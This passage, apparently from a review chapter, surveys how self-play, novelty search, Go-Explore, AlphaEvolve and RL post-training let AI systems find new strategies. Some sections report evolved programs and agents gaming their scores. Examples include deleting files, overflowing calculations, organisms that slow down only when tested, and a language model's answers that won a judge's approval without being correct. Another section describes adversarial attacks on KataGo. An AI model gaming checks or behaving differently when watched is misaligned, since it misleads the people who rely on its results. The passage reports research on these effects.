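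To compare self-play with human games as sources of examples, Silver and colleagues then trained a second network on human games, with the same architecture and form of loss, setting $\pi_a$ to 1 for the move the human played. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set of human games, a record at the time, and was better than the self-play network at predicting professionals' moves. Yet AlphaGo Zero, using the self-play network, defeated the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

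This result is strong evidence that the limit on imitation comes from the examples and not from supervised updates, since both networks learned by gradient descent on targets. The comparison isn't perfect, because self-play also produced far more data (4.9 million games in three days). Silver and colleagues also gave the winner-prediction term a much smaller weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results.

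The more famous scores are harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, but it also had a better network design, which added roughly 1,200 Elo points in a separate test. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic design and algorithm but had started from human games and hand-designed features. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for superhuman play and may have held AlphaGo Master back.

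The network learned much of what the search discovered. The large AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network alone played its most probable move without looking ahead. The AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui was rated only slightly higher than the network alone, at 3,144, although it used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. By Sutton's runtime criterion, the network alone is an ordinary generative model, yet it can play strategies that no human game contained.

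During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over centuries, and later tended to choose previously unknown variations. It learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners meet these long capturing sequences in their first lessons. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, though this successor to AlphaGo Zero had trained without human games.

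That successor, AlphaZero, used one algorithm and architecture for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the time. It made up for the difference by choosing which positions to examine. DeepMind's MuZero later learned its own model of how a game unfolds, so the search no longer had to be given the rules. *Student of Games* extended the combination of search and self-play to poker and other games with hidden information.

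Self-play has limits even in games with perfect information. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), standard AlphaZero failed badly at a game whose optimal play depends on a mathematical invariant, until the researchers added a training signal tied to that invariant. The network's targets come from its own games, so early errors can distort all later examples. The paper also found self-play games in which a player won from a theoretically lost position, which taught the network the wrong value for that position.

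### What human players learned

If self-play programs found ideas that were new to people, human experts should have been able to learn from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that also learns by self-play, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in any earlier game.

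The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. Players also left known sequences earlier. Before the programs arrived, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones in chance of winning. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11.

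Several tests suggest that memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the players' improvement. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among moves later in the opening, when the position was almost always new, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended line. Adding 600,000 program moves to the historical record barely changed the rise in novelty. The study can't establish that novelty caused the improvement, and its measure of quality depends on KataGo's evaluations. *Computers and chess masters* provides separate evidence that access to the programs mattered. Korean players who were in the army and couldn't use the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers did.

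Self-taught Go programs largely arrived at the openings that people already preferred. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the change was modest and soon faded. No new families of openings appeared, and human players had caused a much larger upheaval in the early twentieth century. After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* records, but this longer history makes his claim look exaggerated.

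These findings are consistent if the programs mostly changed how players continue from familiar openings. Shin and colleagues counted any new sequence as novel, and more than half of the novel moves came before move 10. Self-play clearly gave people new ideas for specific sequences, but it didn't replace the broad structure of opening play. The agreement between people and programs suggests that this structure was already good.

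In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's chess and teach them. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play its search preferred from worse alternatives. They counted a concept as useful only if example positions could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

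Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had no control group, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. But their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also notes that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round and then chose another,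 so the scores may understate what they had learned.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that slightly weakened the black king's position, and then retreated to the same square. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmasters found the combination surprising. In Boden's terms this is closest to combinational creativity, though AlphaZero found it without human ideas to combine.

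### Opponents that change the problem

As a self-play system improves, so does its opponent, which can create new problems that nobody designed. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers earned one for seeing them. Neither team earned a reward for using the objects.

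Play went through six phases. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Next, the seekers discovered that they could move a box while standing on it, because the simulated physics let them push themselves along wherever they stood. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

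None of these strategies came from a demonstration, so they were new to the model and to any data it received. Only the trick with the moving boxes surprised the designers, and it relied on a quirk in the simulation. Each phase made the next one useful, since a ramp doesn't help until there is a wall to cross. DeepMind extended the idea in 2021 with XLand, which trained agents on a huge range of generated games and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including forms of hide-and-seek.

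But an opponent that learns in the same way may share the same mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using a method close to AlphaZero's. The attacking program leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

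The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move. It lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo and had not become good at Go. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

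People had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Self-play had apparently hardly explored it either. A plausible reason is that both sides in self-play relied on the same faulty evaluation. The attacking side would not try to capture the ring because it evaluated the ring as safe, so the defending side had no games from which to learn that the ring was vulnerable. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, similarly suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration. They ruled out the use of convolutional networks as the explanation, because a strong Go program they built on a transformer had the same weakness.

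Adding the missing positions to training didn't remove the weakness, so exploration isn't the whole problem. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of self-play games from such positions, and the original attacker's win rate fell to zero in one set of 50 games. After further training, the attacker was winning again, in 47% of games, with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, but a newly trained attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The strongest KataGo network of May 2024 lost 56% of games to another attacker. The networks learned to handle particular versions of what people see as nearly the same pattern.

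Reinforcement learning discovered the attacker's strategy, which was new to people. The algorithm was much the same as KataGo's, but training against a different opponent led to a different strategy.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, trained against varied opponents from the start. In their 2019 *Nature* paper, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues describe a league of current agents, past agents and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Wang and colleagues suggest that such leagues may be more robust than plain self-play, though they require more computation.

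AlphaStar also depended heavily on human data. Its first version learned from almost a million recorded games and ranked above 84% of players by imitation alone. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the agents close to this human-like policy, and some earned rewards for following build orders from human games. A StarCraft strategy may require thousands of coordinated actions before it gives an advantage, so random exploration would almost never complete one. AlphaStar is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that self-play can create strategies without human examples, but better evidence that it can improve on a human starting point. AlphaStar Unplugged, a 2023 DeepMind project, trained agents only on recorded human games, and they beat the original imitation-trained AlphaStar in about 90% of games.

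### Why games suit this kind of learning

Go and chess have exact rules, so a program can simulate the consequences of any move without error, and AlphaGo Zero's search relied on this. A program can also play many games quickly, and a bad move wastes only computing time. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days. Evolutionary searches over computer programs benefit from similar conditions.

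Self-play also avoids batches in which every rollout fails, because in a game without draws one side always wins. Even random play produces wins and losses, so training can start without human demonstrations. As both sides improve, the games stay evenly matched, so the results remain informative at every level of skill.

A game's rules decide the winner, so a player can't win by persuasion. Self-play can go wrong when a less reliable judge replaces the rules. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a language model with about four billion parameters trained on its own answers to school mathematics problems. A language model judged those answers without access to the correct solutions. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Selection raised the acceptance rate by favouring errors that the judge couldn't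 detect.

Go and chess are also zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. In an idealised version of such games, self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, although KataGo's weakness shows that real systems can fall far short of this. When people have to cooperate, even perfect self-play may lead to the wrong behaviour. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The theoretically optimal responder accepts any positive offer, so a program trained against copies of itself may learn to offer almost nothing. Many people would reject that offer as unfair, and the program could not learn this without human data.

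## Experiments that change how a system explores or what it keeps

Self-play combines exploration, selection and an opponent that keeps improving, so we can't tell from a program's success at Go how much each contributed. Other experiments change only how a system explores or which attempts it keeps. Many of the early ones used evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidates and breed from those that score best. These algorithms don't need gradients, so researchers can use them to test what variation and selection achieve without gradient descent.

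### When rewarding progress prevents success

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. In the usual version, a network scored highly if the robot finished close to the goal. In novelty search, it scored highly if the robot finished far from where other robots had finished, including earlier ones recorded in an archive. A third version gave networks random scores. Apart from the scoring, all three versions used the same robot, mazes and evolutionary algorithm.

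| Maze | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

The hard maze is deceptive, meaning that improvements in the score lead away from the solution. Suppose a robot in a dead end finishes 20 units from the goal, while a robot that has started along the correct route finishes 60 units away. Selecting for closeness to the goal keeps the first robot and discards the second. Novelty search rewards reaching the dead end only the first few times. After that, it favours robots that finish somewhere new, and eventually one reaches the goal.

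Novelty search still depends on selection, as the poor results with random scores show. It also needs a way to recognise success. Lehman and Stanley counted a maze as solved only when a robot finished within five units of the goal. This fits Sutton's requirement that discovery include evaluation. But the evaluation doesn't have to measure partial progress, and in a deceptive task such a measure can hinder the search.

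Removing the walls exposed the method's main weakness. A robot could now reach a new place just by heading into the open in a slightly different direction, so most of the novelty had nothing to do with the maze. Novelty is a useful guide only when there are few easy ways to be different. This is a serious problem for language models, which can produce any number of different wrong answers.

Later work used harder mazes. *Surprise search* rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations. It solved the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) in 67 of 100 runs, while novelty search solved it in 48 and selection for progress in none.

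### Remembering promising places and returning to them

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross dangerous rooms and collect keys, and long stretches bring no points. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed earlier failures on two faults. An algorithm could forget how to reach a promising place, or its own exploratory actions could stop it from getting back there. Their method, Go-Explore, repeats four steps:

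1. It picks a previously visited state from an archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It returns to that state, usually by restoring a saved copy of the simulator.
3. It explores from there, which in the Atari experiments meant up to 100 random actions.
4. It groups similar screens into "cells", adds any new cells to the archive, and keeps the best route found to each.

Suppose the first reward lies behind five obstacles, and random actions get past each obstacle once in 100 attempts. An agent that always starts from the beginning will get past all five about once in ten billion attempts, while one that saves its place after each obstacle needs about 500 attempts.

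Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the previous best algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined Go-Explore's cells by room, position, level and keys, the average rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

The Atari exploration phase used no neural network, so gradient descent played no part in finding the routes. Ecoffet and colleagues then trained networks from these routes, partly to make the routes work when the game's controls were unreliable. The training also improved on the routes, which had averaged only 24,758 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strategies were new to the model and came from no human examples, but human players already knew how to get through the early rooms.

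A simulated robot arm provided a better-controlled comparison. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. The policy-gradient algorithm PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. A method that added a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and ran for 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves. Its advantage came partly from restoring the simulator to earlier states, which isn't possible with a physical robot. Another version, which had to return to each state by playing, still averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the more informative cells.

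Exploration can also find useful behaviour that training then erases. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) rewarded a simulated arm for causing events that its own model failed to predict. The arm learned to lift and move cubes without a reward designed for either task. But as lifting became predictable, the reward for it shrank, and new behaviour overwrote the old. Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training and used five of them, chosen at random, as building blocks for learning to lift a red cube. This sped up learning about as much as a hand-designed series of rewards for the task. Saving the copies did not change the exploration, so the benefit came from keeping what it had found.

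### Keeping a network able to learn

Continual backpropagation, which Sutton recommends, applies variation and selection to the units inside a network. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. A network might learn to distinguish cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they had lost so much plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, that they did about as well as a linear model or worse.

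Many units in such networks stop responding or come to duplicate one another. Continual backpropagation uses ordinary gradient descent but also gives each unit a utility score, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it replaces the lowest-scoring unit. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. The new unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm protects new units from replacement for a while because their scores start low.

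With continual backpropagation, networks kept learning new image tasks without losing accuracy. The method also helped in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant trained with PPO alone got better at walking for about three million training steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights added, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

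These results are good evidence of preserved plasticity but not of discovery. In the image tasks, every training example included the correct label, so the networks only had to find a way to predict it. The ant did have to find its own way of walking, but Dohare and colleagues measured its reward, not whether ordinary training could have found the same gait. Plasticity matters for long searches because a system that can no longer learn will make no further discoveries, but preserving it doesn't by itself produce them.

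Dohare and colleagues also conclude that sustained learning requires a random component besides gradient descent, but their own results make this doubtful. With a penalty on large weights and no added randomness, their networks kept improving over at least 5,000 image tasks. Such a penalty may not be enough for language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used this kind of penalty, weight decay, while training models on eight languages in rotation. They periodically tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Copies of all the models, which had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, eventually learned it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle of languages in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. It began later in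 larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

### Selection that leaves the model unchanged

A system can also keep what works without updating any network. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator to evolve single functions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can evolve whole codebases. Both systems come from Google DeepMind.

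A person first supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is itself a program that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

1. The system takes programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
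4. The best correct programs go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

The language model supplies the variation, and its suggestions are far better than random edits. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to try many ideas and a more powerful one for deeper suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The system can divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the database. It can also use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. This helps because a program that scores poorly now may be a necessary step towards a better one. Go-Explore keeps its archive of cells in much the same way and for the same reason.

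The database also changes what the model can reach. As with the five obstacles, the model may be extremely unlikely to find five improvements in a single answer, but if it starts from a program that already has four, it only has to find the fifth. This works only if the evaluator can identify the intermediate programs as worth keeping.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice takes $7 \times 7 = 49$, and for 56 years nobody had found a better method for complex matrices that also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. When the new method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, it saves about 2% of the multiplications at each level. Anyone can verify it by expanding the algebra. The method was new to people, although no parameter of the language model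 had changed. AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 other mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

Researchers have tested what the population adds by removing it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same type, compares its full method with simpler evolution and with no evolution. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time and saw no other solutions. Only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square. With 26 circles, simpler evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method. Showing the model other good programs from the population also helped more than showing it only a program's own ancestors. FunSearch likewise did worse on a combinatorial problem without its evolutionary loop.

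The version without evolution still has an evaluator, which picks the best of many independent attempts, but the scores can't influence later attempts. The comparison therefore measures how much it helps to feed selected programs back into the search.

Feedback can't fully make up for poor variation. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares an evolutionary system that uses only the model's own knowledge with one that can also look up research. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it. The version without research stopped improving after its first generation of changes.

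Since late 2025, researchers have also begun training the model during the search, so the gains go into its parameters as well as the database. ThetaEvolve does this with an eight-billion-parameter model. On a problem about autocorrelation inequalities, where lower is better, the comparison in *CodeEvolve* lists its bound as 1.50313 and AlphaEvolve's as 1.50316, a tiny improvement but with a far smaller model. In tests by ThetaEvolve's developers, the search did consistently worse with the parameters fixed. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on, which suggests that they had learned something general about improving programs.

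In January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described a related method, TTT-Discover, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a mathematician trying to beat a record needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts. With an open-weight model, it improved on the best previous bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a long-standing question in number theory.

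### Bonuses for exploration in language models

RLVR normally explores only by sampling from the current policy. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many attempts to add more deliberate exploration, including rewards for uncertainty, for correct answers the model rarely gives, and for answers that differ in meaning from the others.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured difference using the model's own internal activity. They turned each attempt into a list of features, $h$, by averaging the activity in the network's last layer over the whole answer. For a group of $k$ attempts at the same problem, the bonus is proportional to

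$$h^{\top}\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1} h$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum records which directions the group's features already cover, and the inverse makes the bonus small in well-covered directions. Suppose seven attempts at a problem use algebra and one uses geometry, with perpendicular features of length 1. If $\lambda = 1$, each algebraic attempt gets $1/(1+7) = 0.125$ and the geometric one gets $1/(1+1) = 0.5$.

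Both right and wrong answers can receive the bonus, so GRPO can still update the model when every attempt in a group fails. In that case, the update favours unusual attempts, whether or not they are close to correct.

Tuyls and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. With the bonus, the model did as well in 80 attempts per question as the GRPO-trained model did in 256. Across their three benchmarks, plain GRPO beat the base model when few attempts were allowed but fell behind it when many were. With the bonus, the model matched or beat the base model even with many attempts, so much of the gain over GRPO came from preserving coverage that GRPO would have lost. The answers produced with the bonus were also less probable under the base model than GRPO's were, which suggests some change in the kind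 of answer, although an improbable answer may still use a familiar method.

The same measure can help without training when it is used to choose which of many sampled answers to check. For computer-generated protein sequences, it cut the average number of checks needed to find a plausible one from 240.3 to 6.7, though the checks were software predictions rather than laboratory tests. This fits Foster and colleagues' earlier theorem that clever exploration can reduce the number of evaluations even when it can't reduce the number of samples. But the measure depends on the quality of the model's features, and with weak models it sometimes led to worse choices.

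*ExTra* (2026) reports a larger gain at a smaller $k$. Its method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@16 on six benchmarks from 66.4% with GRPO to 73.2%, and its pass@1 from 47.1% to 52.0%. One part of the method rewards novelty only in correct answers, and alone it added 4.2 points to pass@16. Another part, which regenerates attempts, lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points alone, but the two together added 6.8. Restricting the novelty reward to correct answers avoids rewarding mistakes for being unusual, but the reward can't help with a problem until the model has solved it at least once.

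Exploration bonuses don't always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. They counted how many of 100 questions the model could answer at least once in 64 attempts. Plain reinforcement learning produced a net gain of four questions. With a bonus for retrieving combinations of documents that hadn't yet appeared in the training batch, the net gain was one. The difference of three questions could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think the bonus helped. Unusual documents are easy to retrieve whether or not they help answer the question, just as it was easy to leave the maze once the walls were gone.

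*CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, but caps this bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward because an uncapped bonus could favour improbable nonsense. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the objective to put more weight on the best outcomes. Its method matched rival methods on pass@32 and did substantially better on pass@1. Starting with a strong preference for exploration and reducing it later did no better than a well-chosen fixed setting.

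These experiments support the view that plain RLVR explores too little. They are weaker evidence that better exploration produces answers the base model could not practically have reached, because the models were small and the tests allowed at most a few hundred attempts.

### Selection keeps what the score measures

Better exploration also makes it easier for a system to find faults in its score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. In many of the stories, the algorithm found a solution that scored well but defeated the purpose of the score.

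| Task | What scored well | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Move across the ground | High average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| Repair a faulty sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Reproduce the text in a set of files | Little difference from the files | A program that deleted the files |
| Stop an aircraft as it lands | Low force on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the calculation overflowed to zero |

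Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how common such results are. The stories do show that these results can occur without a language model, human examples or any intention to cheat. Most of the solutions were new to the researchers who had set the task, just as the moving boxes in hide-and-seek surprised OpenAI.

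In one story, Charles Ofria was studying computer programs that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match those in the normal environment. Programs then evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. The filter removed programs that copied quickly during the test, so the faster programs that survived were those that copied slowly during it. He solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the normal environment.

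Most of the repairs in the collection were similarly specific. Karl Sims's simulated creatures had fallen over instead of walking, so he let each body settle before measuring its speed. He also fixed errors in the simulated physics that other creatures had exploited, and selection then produced creatures that moved realistically. AlphaEvolve users face the same task. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months identifying constraints they hadn't originally stated, so that a high score would lead to a valid solution.

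## Experiments on language models whose training data are known

If a language model first solves a problem after reinforcement learning, it may have learned a new method, or it may be using an old one more often. Outsiders usually can't search the pretraining text for the old method, and a limited number of samples from the base model can easily miss it.

Some researchers avoid this problem by generating the pretraining data themselves from known rules and training a small model on nothing else, so they know exactly what the model has seen. Others take a released model and invent a task for it, with made-up functions or an unfamiliar notation. This lets them study larger models, but they still don't know which general abilities the model started with.

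### A grammar with checkable steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch on a made-up grammar of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to two letters. A contraction reverses an expansion by replacing a string with its letter. In one version of the grammar, a expands to qs, q to nd and s to iq, so a few expansions can turn the letter a into the word ndiq. Three contractions lead back:

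1. nd becomes q, which turns ndiq into qiq.
2. iq becomes s, which turns qiq into qs.
3. qs becomes a.

The pretraining text consisted of long chains of single expansions and contractions, chosen at random with no target. After pretraining, the model received words made by expanding a target letter and had to contract them back to it. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended with the target letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps in between obeyed the grammar.

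Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens. At the easiest of five levels, a solution that contracts one string at a time fits within this limit. With each level after that, it runs over by one more step. The model therefore had to shorten the solution to solve the harder problems. Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every shortcut it took.

| Type of contraction | Example | Basis in the grammar |
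|---|---|---|
| Primitive | qs → a | A single rule |
| Macro | qiq → a | Combines iq → s with qs → a |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| Spurious | diq → a | None |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems (17.5%) given 1,024 attempts at each. Ten of the 14 were at the easiest level, three at the second and one at the third. It solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there was probably below one in 10,000. After training with GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on problems from the three easiest levels.

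Early in training, successful solutions consisted mainly of primitive contractions, which the model was getting better at. Macros began to increase only around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model kept finding new macros throughout training, but by the end it mostly reused earlier ones, so it had built up a stable set of shortcuts.

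Macros and parallel contractions appeared nowhere in the pretraining text, so they were new to the data, which no study of a commercial model can establish with the same certainty. The evidence that the solved problems were new to the model is weaker, because the token limit created much of the difficulty. The base model might have solved more of the problems with room to write out every step. Training added a way to do in one step what the model could already do, less reliably, in several.

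The arrangement of the pretraining text affected whether reinforcement learning produced macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, an unweighted choice picks the contraction a quarter of the time, and a weight of four raises this to four sevenths. With low weights, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros. A text with as many contractions as one of the more successful texts, but fewer in a row, worked about as badly as the unweighted text. This makes sense, because a macro leaves out the intermediate lines of a run of contractions, and the model first has to learn such runs.

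### Learning from failed attempts

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, with the same problems and number of attempts per problem as for GRPO. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it and overtook rejection fine-tuning, especially on the hardest problems.

More exploration doesn't explain GRPO's better performance, because the model trained by rejection fine-tuning also tried many steps that weren't rules of the grammar. Most of those steps were spurious, while under GRPO spurious steps stayed rare and a growing share of the shortcuts were valid.

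A short calculation suggests why. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and some step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside details such as the KL penalty, GRPO makes the step more common if

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive and less common if it is negative. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The result is $1/2 - 2/2 = -1/2$, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on everything in the two successes, including the spurious step. A valid macro that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1, and both methods reinforce it.

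The two methods are related, since rejection fine-tuning on fresh attempts amounts to a basic policy gradient. They differ in practice because real training uses small groups of attempts, in which the failures carry information that rejection fine-tuning discards. In Sutton's terms, both methods had plenty of variation and the same evaluation, but GRPO was more effective at retention.

### From fixed strings to general operations

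Letters in the grammar have no meaning, so every macro is a fixed string, and the model may have memorised the strings that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on circuits of logic gates with Qwen3-4B, a released model about a hundred times larger. One gate is exclusive or, written ⊕, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The model can simplify A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) in two steps, by replacing B ⊕ B with 0 and then reducing A ⊕ 0 to A, or it can use a macro that rewrites the whole expression as A in one step.

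Supervised training first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, with meaningless tokens in place of the gates' names. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each solution used at least one valid macro and contained no invalid steps.

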